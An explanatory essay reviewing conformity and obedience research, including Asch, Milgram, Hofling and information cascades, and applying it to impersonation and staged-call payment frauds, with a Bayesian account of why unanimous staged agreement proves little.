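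Judging whether a confidential payment is proper is much harder than matching two lines, so a finance employee has more reason to rely on other people. Deutsch and Gerard predicted, but did not test, that people would rely less on a group for information if they thought its members were just as uncertain as they were. On a staged call, however, the supposed executives appear to know all about the deal.

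Writing an answer down first produced the largest reductions in the table. The unsigned sheet worked about as well as the signed one, although the experimenters had promised not to collect it. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that people still felt someone might see what they had written. The erasable pad, which really was private, had a weaker effect. Having an opinion before hearing the group's helped, and it helped more when people could imagine having to account for it.

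### How many people, and how united?

Asch also varied the size of the group. Participants made errors on 3.6% of the critical trials when one person contradicted them, 13.6% when two did, and 31.8% when three did. Adding more people barely changed the rate, which was 31.2% with fifteen opponents.

Later researchers have questioned whether the effect levels off at three. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined the results of 133 experiments and found that larger groups produced more conformity. A curve that is almost flat after three people fitted the American data no better than a straight line. The main analysis covered groups of up to 13, so it offers little guidance on whether the 90 or so members of an OPCOPRO chat group were more persuasive than a dozen would have been.

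When one other person answered correctly, participants made about a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group. They generally liked this ally and found him reassuring, but denied that he was the reason for their independence.

In one variation, participants' error rate fell to 9% even though the dissenter always chose a line further from the truth than the group's choice. He could not have confirmed what they saw, but he may have made it less embarrassing to disagree, which would weaken normative influence, or shown that people in the room could get the answer wrong, which would weaken informational influence. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

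When an ally joined the majority after six trials, participants began to make about as many errors as people who had never had an ally. Their errors increased less when the ally left the room instead, supposedly for an appointment with the dean.

Fraudsters can make sure that none of their characters dissents, so only a real person, such as a colleague, could side with a victim who has doubts. The non-disclosure agreements and calls for secrecy in the documented cases help to keep the victim from consulting such a person.

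### Later replications

Bond and Smith's 133 experiments came from 17 countries and involved 4,627 people. On average, participants gave the group's answer on 29% of the trials in which the group was wrong. The rate in individual experiments ranged from 0% to 60%. The closest copies of Asch's 1956 experiment averaged 25%, well below his 37%. In the United States, conformity had declined since the 1950s.

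Conformity also tended to be higher in collectivist countries, where people are more inclined to put a group's goals ahead of their own. Collectivism is a poor explanation for the Hong Kong and Singapore frauds, though, because only one of the experiments took place in Hong Kong and none in Singapore, and similar frauds have succeeded in Italy and, according to prosecutors, the United States and Britain.

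Among the American experiments, the meta-analysis also found no significant difference in conformity between experiments where the group would learn the participant's answer and those where it wouldn't. Only 14 of all 133 experiments kept the answer from the group, so this is weak evidence that privacy has no effect, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on Asch's 14 latecomers.

A more recent experiment paid some participants for accuracy. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and placed each with five confederates, who gave wrong answers on six of ten line comparisons. All participants received 20 Swiss francs for taking part, and about half also earned one franc for each correct answer. The error rate was 33% without the extra payment and 25% with it. A small reward therefore removed about a quarter of the effect,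 but it is unclear what a large one would do.

Earlier research on whether paying people for accuracy reduces conformity gave mixed results. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues in which a chance to win $20 for accuracy roughly halved conformity on easy tasks but increased it on difficult ones. In another team's online quiz, paying for correct answers made people more likely to choose the most popular answer. Individual rewards eliminated conformity in another experiment, but only ten people were in that condition.

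These findings may be compatible. When money is at stake, someone who can see the right answer has a reason to trust their own judgment, while someone who can't may decide that the group is the best guide available. If so, a large payment might make an employee more eager to hear what colleagues think rather than more independent. But Baron's experiment had only 90 participants across four conditions, so the difference between easy and difficult tasks needs confirmation.

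Franzen and Mader then asked the same participants five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, and randomly varied whether the confederates answered yes or no. When the confederates said yes to giving trade unions more power, 72% of participants also said yes, but only 29% did when the confederates said no. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

That is close to the result for lines, and the two figures are comparable because both measure how many answers depended on which way the group went. It suggests that people also conform on questions with no correct answer when they have to reply aloud. The researchers did not ask for the participants' opinions again in private, so some may have changed their minds and others may just have been polite. The participants also might not have held strong views on the general questions they were asked.

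### Colleagues and outsiders

Most of these experiments surrounded participants with fellow students they did not know. Fraudsters often imitate people from the victim's own company, which might make the group more influential. *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990) investigated whether people conform more to a group they consider their own. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), a paper on conformity in AI models, reports that participants in that study accepted an obviously wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from members of their own group and 8% when it came from outsiders.

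Abrams and colleagues concluded that how people categorise themselves can be crucial to social influence. Other studies found similar but less dramatic results. Bond and Smith found less conformity to outsiders in the American experiments, but the difference was not significant when they included other countries and took cultural values into account. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 experiment with political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, who also conformed more to their own group.

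Belonging to the same group is different from being friends, however. In an experiment in *Differences in Conformity among Friends and Strangers*, people gave the confederates' wrong answer more often when the confederates were strangers than when they were friends. Asch found no clear difference. At one of his three colleges, the confederates were often acquaintances or friends of the participant. The error rate was 33% at that college and 43% and 39% at the other two, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

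People may find it easier to contradict a friend, who is unlikely to think less of them for it, than a stranger who is still forming an opinion of them. A fraudster may have the best chance of deceiving an employee on a call with executives from head office, because the employee and the executives belong to the same company but hardly know one another. No experiment described here tested that combination, and the executives' rank adds a pressure that Asch avoided by using fellow students.

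### Did Asch really show that people conform?

Asch's participants gave the correct answer on 63% of critical trials, even though everyone else in the room had contradicted them. Many critics find this more striking than the conformity. The psychologists Ronald Friend, Yvonne Rafferty and Dana Bramel surveyed textbooks in 1990 and found that most emphasised conformity. Friend later updated the survey and found that the emphasis had grown stronger, according to *The truth about our norm core* (Harford, 2015). Jarrett (2015) writes in *Textbook coverage of this classic social psychology study has become increasingly biased* that the experiments arguably showed how independent people can be.

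Asch wrote that what participants saw influenced them far more than the group did, and he criticised theories that treated people as naturally submissive.

How conformist the participants appear depends heavily on the statistic chosen. A textbook can truthfully report that three quarters of them conformed at least once, or that 95% defied the group at least once, since only six of the 123 went along every time. Cognition and Culture's *On conformism among social psychologists* discusses the first measure as a "zero-tolerance norm", under which a single agreement with the group is enough to label someone a conformist.

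The same article presents a deeper objection from the psychologists Bert Hodges and Anne Geyer, who question Asch's assumption that a participant ought to report what he sees and ignore what everyone else says. If eight people with normal eyesight all disagree with you about a line, it is sensible to wonder whether you are sitting at a bad angle. Some of the "errors" may therefore have been reasonable responses to misleading evidence. The weight the group deserved depends on whether its members judged independently, and in this case they did not.

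These criticisms change what the experiments show about human character, but the effect remains. A unanimous group raised the error rate from under 1% to 37% in Asch's experiment, and to about a quarter or a third in later ones, though most people resisted most of the time.

The most relevant figure for fraud may be the error rate on the first critical trial, before participants had any experience of contradicting the group. On that trial, 17% gave the wrong answer, and they went on to make errors on about seven or eight of the remaining eleven. They were in a similar position to a victim who approves one transfer and then receives instructions for another. The 17% rate can't be applied directly to employees, since students judging lines had nothing to lose and the first trial may have been unusual, but fraudsters need only a few victims if they try enough companies.

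The experiments also left out the choice that matters most in the fraud cases, which is whether to check. Asch asked participants afterwards whether they thought a ruler would have proved them right, but nobody could use one during the experiment. The Arup employee, by contrast, could have contacted head office before sending any money. Asch's results show how a group can change what people say when they have no way to check, but not that a group stops people from checking when they could.

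## Why do people obey a superior instead of checking?

Asch's confederates were fellow students who had no authority over the participant. In most of the documented company frauds, the first impostor posed as a chief executive or chief financial officer, whose requests employees are used to carrying out. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, studied obedience to authority in 1961 and 1962, and some versions of his experiment also put a group in the room.

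### Milgram's experiment

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version of the experiment. Forty men, including postal clerks, salesmen and engineers, came to Yale for what they thought was a study of memory. Each met an experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a mild-mannered man who seemed to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram. A rigged draw made the participant the "teacher" and the other man the "learner".

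The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room. He told the participant to give the learner an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts and were labelled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The learner received no shocks, but at 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and after 315 he fell silent. If the participant objected, the experimenter used up to four set replies, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". He stopped the session only if the participant still refused after the fourth.

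Twenty-six of the 40 men went to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Fourteen Yale psychology students had read a description of the experiment beforehand, and the most pessimistic predicted that 3% of people would go to 450 volts. Many of the men sweated, trembled or stuttered as they continued. The experimenter could do little to penalize them for stopping, since they would keep their $4.50 payment whatever they did.

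### What happened when others joined in

Milgram went on to run 23 versions, most with 40 participants and some with 20. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled 21 of them and found that 44% of the 740 participants went to 450 volts. The usual baseline is the second version, in which the participant could hear the learner cry out. In the group versions, the other "teachers" were all confederates.

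| Version of Milgram's experiment | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: one experimenter gives the orders | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Two other teachers urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
| Another teacher gives the shocks while the participant reads out the questions | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Two other teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 4 of 20 | 20% |
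| No orders; two other teachers propose ever stronger shocks | 7 of 40 | 17.5% |
| No orders; the participant chooses the level alone | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
| Experimenter leaves and puts another teacher in charge | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Experimenter leaves a telephone number | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |

Peers were much better at reducing obedience than at increasing it. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, two peers who refused led 21 of the 25 people who would have obeyed to refuse, while two who urged obedience persuaded only 4 of the 15 who would have refused. In Haslam and colleagues' analysis, the first effect was highly reliable and the second fell just short of statistical significance.

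A fraudster who can already impersonate a chief executive convincingly may therefore gain less from adding fake colleagues who approve than from keeping a real, sceptical colleague away from the victim. But Milgram's participants could hear for themselves that something was wrong. Approval from fake colleagues may matter more to a clerk who can't tell whether a deal is proper.

Obedience was highest when another teacher gave the shocks. In that version, the participant had a cooperative partner and no longer had to press the switch, and either change could explain the result. Companies often divide the work of making a payment in a similar way. One employee prepares the transfer and another releases it, and each may feel that the other is responsible for the decision.

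Peers had limited influence without an authority's backing. In one version, the experimenter gave no orders. The three teachers each proposed a shock level and the lowest was used, so the participant could keep the shocks low without defying anyone. Only seven of 40 participants let the shocks reach the maximum. Across all the versions, Haslam and colleagues found that explicit orders to increase the shocks were the strongest influence.

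Disagreement between authorities also greatly reduced obedience. According to Scientific American, nobody reached 450 volts when two experimenters gave conflicting instructions. The table shows four of 20 because Haslam and colleagues counted only the second part of that version, as the first part ended at 150 volts. Milgram never tested two experimenters who agreed, which would have been the closest match to a chief executive backed by a lawyer.

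He did test whether an authority could pass its power to someone else. When the experimenter put another teacher in charge of the shock levels before leaving, 11 of 20 participants obeyed that person to the end. When the other teacher merely suggested the levels, four of 20 did. In the frauds that used a relay, the false chief executive also introduced the lawyer or told the employee to make contact. Without that introduction, a stranger who called and claimed to be a lawyer would probably have had less influence.

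### Orders by telephone

Obedience fell by almost two thirds when the experimenter left the room and could be reached only by telephone. Some participants told him that they were raising the shocks when they weren't. Another participant, worried about the learner, who had gone quiet, rang the experimenter three times but checked with no one else. The experimenter, who had given him the order, told him to carry on, and he went to 450 volts.

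A hospital experiment in 1966, however, found that a remote authority can be powerful. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling had an unknown caller telephone nurses on duty, say he was a doctor and ask them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The drug did not exist, but Hofling had put a bottle in the medicine cabinet, labelled with a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. The caller promised to sign the paperwork later. Hospital rules forbade giving a drug on such an order, yet 21 of the 22 nurses prepared to do so before an observer stopped them.

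The two results conflict less than they seem to. Milgram's participants were in an unfamiliar situation and had heard the learner protest. The nurses were doing a familiar job in which doctors often gave instructions, and the patient wasn't complaining. About half of the nurses said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the dose was excessive. They seem to have relied on the doctor's order instead of reading the label carefully, so they had no doubts to overcome.

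Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the hospital experiment in 1977, but used Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and let the nurses talk to colleagues before acting. The caller also used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, which should have made the order more convincing. Only two of the 18 nurses prepared the overdose.

A nurse who knows the usual dose of Valium can see that the order is wrong without having to trust the label over the doctor. A colleague who has not spoken to the doctor may also spot the mistake, and hearing that another nurse is uneasy makes it less embarrassing to ring back. Stopping to talk also gives the nurse time to look at the label again. Rank and Jacobson changed both the drug and the access to colleagues at once, so their result can't show which mattered more. Nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors in the eleven years between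 the experiments.

A clerk who receives an unusual payment request is more like Hofling's nurses if the deal is unfamiliar and secret. Secrecy keeps the clerk from consulting a colleague, as the alleged "Lawyer Call" script was meant to do. Even when a colleague is consulted, they are little help if they rely on the first person's account, as happened at Fideuram.

Some people will obey even abusive orders from a caller they have never met. For at least ten years from 1994, a man posing as a police officer telephoned restaurants and grocery stores in the United States, mostly in small towns, and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. More than 70 such calls were reported in 30 states. Police said the calls ended after they arrested a suspect in 2004, though a jury later acquitted him.

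In the best-known case, at a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, the caller told an assistant manager that he also had her manager on the line. The caller thus simulated consensus without a second person having to speak. The hoax ended when a maintenance worker refused to take part. The assistant manager then rang her manager, who had been asleep at home and knew nothing about it. We can't work out a success rate from these calls, because managers who hung up at once had little reason to report them.

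### Do Milgram's results hold up?

Milgram wrote that nearly all his participants believed they were giving painful shocks. When the experimenters asked how painful the last few shocks had been, the average answer was 13.4 on a 14-point scale. But Gina Perry, who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*, concluded from his archive that only about half the participants fully believed the set-up, and that two thirds of those people disobeyed. Recordings also show that the experimenter often went beyond his four scripted replies, so participants faced more pressure than the published method suggests.

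If Perry is right, Milgram's headline figure overstates how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger. But participants who had given the maximum shock had a motive to say later that they had suspected a trick. Even by Perry's figures, about a third of the participants who believed the shocks were real obeyed to the end.

Charles Sheridan and Richard King addressed the problem by telling students to give a puppy real, though apparently harmless, shocks. Twenty of the 26 students continued to the end, including all 13 women. Nestar Russell and John Picard, who criticised Perry's conclusions, pointed out that researchers in many countries had run more than twenty similar experiments, most of which supported Milgram's findings.

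Doubts about whether Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real matter less for fraud. Disbelief could have raised his obedience rate, because participants who thought the shocks were fake had less reason to stop, but a clerk who thinks the chief executive is fake has a strong reason not to pay.

Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's experiment in 2009. He stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out, because most of Milgram's participants who went past that point had continued to the end. In Burger's version, 70% were ready to go on after 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's comparable version, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is good evidence that people still obey in the early part of the experiment, but we have to infer that they would have continued to 450 volts.

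Burger also had some participants watch another teacher refuse to continue, and 63% of them were still ready to go on. Milgram had found that peers can break obedience, but the results may differ because the dissenters behaved differently. Milgram used two, who quit after the learner had protested strongly, while Burger used one, who quit at 90 volts, before the learner had asked to stop. A single colleague who backs out early, without an obvious reason, may look oversensitive, so it would be unwise to assume that any expression of doubt will lead a clerk to stop obeying.

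### Rank or a shared cause?

Milgram himself argued that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for what they do. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (Haslam and Reicher, 2012) argues instead that people who obey are willing followers of a cause. On this account, Milgram's participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the value of his research. (Alexander Haslam, who co-wrote this paper, is a different psychologist from Nick Haslam, who led the pooled analysis.)

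Part of their evidence comes from the experimenter's scripted replies. Participants tended to continue when he said that the experiment required it, but typically refused when he said they had no choice. If people simply obeyed orders, the bluntest order should have worked best. However, Milgram's experimenter gave the replies in a fixed sequence, so only people who had already resisted three times were told they had no choice. Those people may have been the least likely to obey any order.

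*Shock Treatment*, a later paper on the same theory, describes another test. Researchers gave people descriptions of the different versions of Milgram's experiment and asked how strongly each would lead a participant to identify with the experimenter or the learner. Obedience had been higher in the versions that people rated as encouraging identification with the experimenter. But Milgram never measured identification, and the paper acknowledges that these ratings were made long after his experiments.

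The two groups also interpret one of Milgram's versions differently. In that version, he moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, where 19 of 40 participants obeyed. Haslam and Reicher see this drop as support for their view, since people should care less about the work of an unknown company. But Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting. When Milgram changed the actors playing the experimenter and learner in one of the Yale versions, 20 of 40 participants obeyed.

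A more direct test gave mixed results. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, told participants that they were helping either neuroscience or social science, expecting neuroscience to seem more like real science. Participants then did an online task modelled on Milgram's. Those in the neuroscience group continued longer in the first two studies but not in the third. Identification probably contributes to obedience, but the evidence that it is the main cause is fairly limited.

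There are other explanations, and several could be true at once. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, a study in Milgram's style, lists some of them. People may fear being disliked for openly defying an authority. They may be too surprised by an unexpected role to think clearly, or may find it hard to abandon something they have started. The economist Robert Shiller suggests a simpler explanation, that people have learned from experience that experts are usually right when they say something is all right.

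### What each explanation predicts for the clerk

A clerk whose chief executive asks for help with a confidential deal is in a different moral position from Milgram's teachers. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* lists a demand that the person sees as immoral among the typical elements of obedience. But paying for a company purchase is not immoral, and executives are entitled to ask for it. The clerk may therefore feel much less reluctance than a teacher who could hear a man shouting through a wall. However, the clerk usually has more time to check the request and can do so by phone.

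If Milgram is right about the agentic state, a plain order should work about as well as a carefully explained one. The clerk would pay because the chief executive is responsible for the decision, and would be less likely to pay if the company made clear that the clerk was responsible too. A junior colleague's doubts might not do much to prevent the payment, but a contrary instruction from another senior person should help, as it did when Milgram's experimenters disagreed.

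Shiller's explanation implies that the clerk's knowledge matters more than the executive's rank. The request would be most persuasive when the deal was unfamiliar and a supposed expert, such as a lawyer, could explain it. A clerk who handled acquisitions every month would be harder to fool, like the nurses who knew the right dose of Valium. Experience does not always help, though, since the request at Fideuram looked normal to people used to large deals.

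Haslam and Reicher's theory predicts that the most loyal employees would be most at risk. A clerk should be more likely to comply when told that the company needs help than when threatened with disciplinary action. Many of the fraudsters did ask for help, and the Singapore businessman believed that he was providing urgent funds for his government. This fits the theory, but real executives also tend to ask politely, so the wording may only have made the impersonation more convincing. The theory also implies that loyalty could protect companies if they taught staff that checking a payment serves the company.

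If people fail to check mainly because of embarrassment or momentum, fraudsters should do especially well by getting small commitments early. A clerk who has already replied, joined a call and signed a non-disclosure agreement would find it awkward to ask whether the chief executive is real, and a private way of checking would help. But people can resist momentum, as the Singapore finance director did when he contacted his bank after the fraudsters asked for a second, larger payment.

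The documented frauds can't show which explanation is best, because the fraudsters used rank, expertise, appeals for help and small commitments together. In phishing trials, researchers send employees harmless imitations of fraudulent messages and can vary these tactics one at a time.

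## When is agreement good evidence, and how does a fake group exploit it?

People also take their cue from others who have no authority over them. In *Influence*, a popular book on persuasion, the psychologist Robert Cialdini called this social proof and argued that people see an action as more correct when others are doing it. He expected the effect to be strongest when people are unsure what to do and when the others resemble them. He regarded social proof as a shortcut that usually works. It fails when someone fakes the evidence, as television producers do when they add recorded laughter to a comedy.

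In 1969, Milgram, Leonard Bickman and Lawrence Berkowitz had assistants stop on a busy New York street and stare up at a window. According to Behaviour Change (2014), a blog on persuasion, 4% of passers-by stopped when one person was staring, and 40% stopped when fifteen were. Later research suggests that crowds have a weaker effect. Andrew Gallup of Princeton University filmed pedestrians and tracked where they looked. National Geographic's *What are you looking at?* reports that they tended to follow other people's gaze, but much less than popular psychology books claim, and that there was no tipping point.

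The people who stopped in New York acted reasonably, since looking up takes only a moment and fifteen people staring at a window are a fairly good sign that there is something to see. The passers-by could not know that all fifteen were following the same instructions.

### What five endorsements are worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much this matters. In terms of odds, it works like this for a payment request:

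Odds after an endorsement = odds before it × (chance of the endorsement if the request is genuine ÷ chance of it if the request is bad)

Suppose a clerk thinks an unusual request is as likely to be genuine as bad, so the odds are 1 to 1. Each colleague would endorse 80% of genuine requests and 20% of bad ones. An endorsement is therefore four times as likely if the request is genuine, and hearing one raises the odds to 4 to 1. If the colleagues judge independently, each further endorsement multiplies the odds by four again. Five endorsements give odds of 1,024 to 1, or a 99.9% probability that the request is genuine.

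Independence here means that, among genuine requests, knowing one colleague's answer doesn't help the clerk predict another's, and that the same is true among bad requests.

Now suppose that one person decides what all five colleagues say. After the first endorsement, the other four will follow whether or not the request is genuine, so the clerk's odds should stay at 4 to 1. Even that is too high if the person in control is a fraudster, who will produce an endorsement for a bad request whenever possible. If bad requests come with five endorsements as often as genuine ones do, the odds stay at 1 to 1.

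Researchers can measure how often AI models make the same mistakes, but the clerk has to guess whether the colleagues are independent. The next table assumes that a fraudster stages the whole group for a small share of bad requests, and that a staged group always agrees.

| Colleagues who endorse the request, with none against | Odds if all are independent | Odds if 1% of bad requests have a staged group | Odds if 10% do |
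|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 13 to 1 | 4.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 29 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| 4 | 256 to 1 | 35 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 32 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

If there is a 1% chance that the group is staged, five endorsements give odds of about 32 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1, and each endorsement after the fourth lowers the odds. Five honest colleagues who each approve 80% of genuine requests will all approve one only about a third of the time, and ten will do so about one time in nine, whereas a staged group always agrees. Perfect agreement in a large enough group is therefore a reason for suspicion. By this reasoning, the weeks without dissent in the OPCOPRO chat groups should have worried investors.

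The percentages are invented, and colleagues would agree far more often about a routine payment. Most requests are genuine, so a clerk would usually start with better than even odds, and every figure in the table would rise in proportion. But the limit on what agreement can prove does not depend on the 80% and 20%. If the clerk starts with even odds and 1% of bad requests come with a fake group that always agrees, no number of endorsements can raise the odds above 100 to 1.

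### Why agreement usually deserves trust

Following others makes sense even when nobody knows who the experts are. People who separately arrive at nearly the same number are probably close to the truth, because there are usually many wrong answers they could have given and only one right one. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) uses simulations to show that, under a wide range of conditions, people whose answers converge tend to be more accurate and more competent. This result depends on their estimates being independent and not biased in the same direction.

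People seem to reason this way. In six experiments with 1,197 participants in the UK, Pfänder and colleagues found that people judged informants who agreed to be more accurate and more competent, even with no other information about them. The inference was weaker when the informants were systematically biased, so participants paid some attention to why the informants agreed, as well as to how many did.

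### Agreement without a liar

A group can also produce worthless agreement when everyone in it is honest and sensible. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models of what economists now call an information cascade, in which people make a choice one after another. Each person has some private information and can see what earlier people chose, but not what they knew. At some point it becomes sensible for people to ignore their own information and copy the earlier choices.

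A simple game shows how this happens. An experimenter secretly picks one of two urns. Urn A contains two red balls and one blue, and urn B contains two blue and one red. Players take turns to draw a ball from the chosen urn, look at it privately, put it back and say aloud which urn they think the experimenter picked.

The first player draws red and says A, and the second does the same. The third draws blue, but can work out that the first two drew red. Two red balls and one blue make A twice as likely as B, so the third player says A as well. The fourth player learns nothing from the third's answer, because the third would have said A whatever colour came up. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also says A, as does everyone after that.

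If twenty players end up saying A, their agreement rests on two balls and justifies odds of only 4 to 1 in favor of A. When the urn is really B, the first two players will both draw red one time in nine, which leads the whole line to guess wrong.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested a game of this kind in the laboratory in 1997, paying participants for correct answers. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible, and some led participants to choose the wrong urn.

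Payment approvals can work similarly when each manager sees the earlier signatures. A fraudster then needs to fool only the first person, as at Fideuram.

In three experiments, Richardson, Davis and Keil (2025), in *Agenda setting and The Emperor’s New Clothes*, found that people could diagnose a cascade from informants' speaking order and social status. Listeners may reasonably discount a junior employee's agreement with a chief executive who has just spoken. But on a staged call, the fraudster chooses the speaking order and can have the junior employee speak first.

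### Do people notice a shared source?

In a real office, it can be hard to find out who told whom. Experimenters can avoid this by telling participants exactly how the reports are connected.

Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants in Bonn to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container, and paid them for accuracy. Four computers each produced an unbiased but imprecise estimate. Some participants saw all four estimates. Others saw the first computer's estimate and three reports, each averaging that estimate with one from a different computer. The instructions explained this in detail, and participants had to answer questions to show they understood.

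In one round, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Participants who received the mixed reports saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover the hidden 9 by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12, and find the other two numbers the same way. If they just averaged the four reports, they would get 9.88, because the 12 would receive five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. The median answer was 7.95 among people who saw the separate estimates and 9.2 among those who saw the mixed reports.

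The true number in that round was 10, so double-counting happened to help, but over all ten rounds it cost participants money. In the data for the published version of the study, Enke and Zimmermann report that participants earned an average of €10.25 with the mixed reports and €12.92 with the separate estimates.

They also scored each person on a scale from 0, for handling the overlap correctly, to 1, for ignoring it completely. The median score with the mixed reports was 0.68, and tripling the possible reward lowered it only slightly, to 0.65. Individual scores varied widely. When the researchers sorted participants statistically into two types, about 17% handled the overlap almost perfectly and the rest mostly ignored it.

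Poor arithmetic was not the main reason people failed at this task. In a less complex version, the median score was 0.00. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) concluded that most participants had the necessary skills but approached the problem in the wrong way once it became moderately complex. Drawing their attention to the overlap and to the independent estimates underneath helped a great deal. This is fairly encouraging, because directing people's attention is much easier than teaching them statistics.

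The container task is artificial, but in an earlier version of their study, the two economists found the same mistake when they gave people newspaper articles containing two related forecasts of German economic growth.

### The illusion of consensus

In the first experiment of *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, and one pessimistic article. Another group read the same set, except that all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A baseline group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the optimistic claim, from 0 to 100.

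The researchers repeated this with several changes, using 240 new participants each time.

| Experiment by Yousif and colleagues | Points above baseline with four separate sources | Points above baseline with one repeated source |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax policy | 12 | 11 |
| News articles, with participants asked to identify the sources before rating | 14 | 11 |
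| News articles, counting only people who had said separate sources were more believable | 20 | 14 |
| News articles about a bear on a school campus | 23 | 4 |

In the first four experiments, repeating one source was almost as persuasive as citing four, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. Participants could pick out the sources at well above chance, so they had not simply overlooked the names. The result held when the researchers excluded those who could not identify the sources.

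It is safer to conclude that people discount a repeated source too little than that they don't discount it at all. In the fourth experiment, half the participants said beforehand that separate sources would be more believable, and they then rated separate sources six points higher than the repeated source. An experiment with only about 40 people in each group could easily fail to confirm a real difference of that size. The third experiment also showed signs of a partial discount once the researchers removed the most extreme ratings.

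The bear experiment shows that people can recognize when repetition adds little evidence. The sources were pupils who said that a bear was or was not there. Four articles quoting the same pupil add almost nothing to that pupil's report, and participants gave them little extra weight. An economic forecast, by contrast, calls for judgment, so a reader may assume that four journalists chose the same economist because she was good.

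The staged meetings raise both kinds of question. Whether the director sent an email is a question of fact, like the one about the bear, and a clerk may see that colleagues who know of the request only from that email have no further evidence. Whether a secret acquisition is a good use of the company's money is closer to the forecast. If the laboratory results carry over, repeated endorsement should do more to convince the clerk that a payment is proper than to convince them of who asked for it.

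### When the illusion weakens

Some later researchers doubted that the participants had made a mistake. Four economists may all use the same government statistics, so they are not necessarily independent. Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, describe an experiment in which people gave more weight to a consensus when the researchers emphasised that its sources were independent. They also point out that a source that has persuaded several people may be more reliable than one that has persuaded nobody, since each of those people could have rejected it.

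In their own experiment, every participant saw 60 claims, each with four social media posts about it. The posters explained how a study had persuaded them, and either all four cited the same study or each cited a different one. About two thirds of participants did not distinguish between shared and separate studies. Of the rest, three quarters found separate studies more convincing and one quarter found a shared study more convincing. The journal version, *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (Alister, Ransom and colleagues, 2025), reports results for 78 American adults. Almost all of them moved towards the consensus, and most were insensitive to whether it was independent.

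Repeating the same source can eventually stop making people more confident. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed people up to ten posts in favour of genetically modified crops. After four supporting posts, confidence was similar whether the posts cited one expert or several. As the number rose to ten, confidence kept growing among people who saw a new expert each time, but levelled off among those who saw the same one. A second experiment with posts against the crops gave a similar result. Both experiments covered only this topic, on which few people have firm opinions.

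The protection came from seeing the same name repeatedly. Fraudsters avoid that by giving each character its own name, face and job, so a tenth fake colleague looks to the victim like a tenth expert rather than the first one repeated.

### Do people trust others too little?

In games like the one with the urns, though, players tended to follow others too little. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled data from 13 such experiments. When players would have earned more by following others than by trusting their own draw, they still trusted their own draw in most cases. The average player went against it only when the odds that it was misleading were above 2 to 1, although anything better than even should have been enough.

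In their comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) analysed about 30,000 decisions, mostly from the same experiments. Weizsäcker had used the results to estimate how informative the draws were, while they used the true probabilities set by the experimenters. This made the bias smaller but did not remove it. When players should have followed others, they did so 60% of the time, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%, and the threshold fell to about 1.6 to 1. Players still earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned them, so the mistake did not cost them much.

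These players may have undervalued other people's choices and misunderstood how those choices were connected. Enke and Zimmermann mention an earlier analysis of cascade experiments in which many players failed to recognise that others were copying, and so treated each choice as stronger evidence than it was. A player can make that mistake and still give too much weight to the ball they drew themselves.

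The Arup employee suspected phishing when the first email arrived, and that suspicion was much like a private draw from the urn. If people generally overrate their own information, we would expect him to have held on to it. Perhaps he didn't because the meeting felt like first-hand evidence. He thought he was seeing and hearing his colleagues, whereas the urn players only heard what others had decided.

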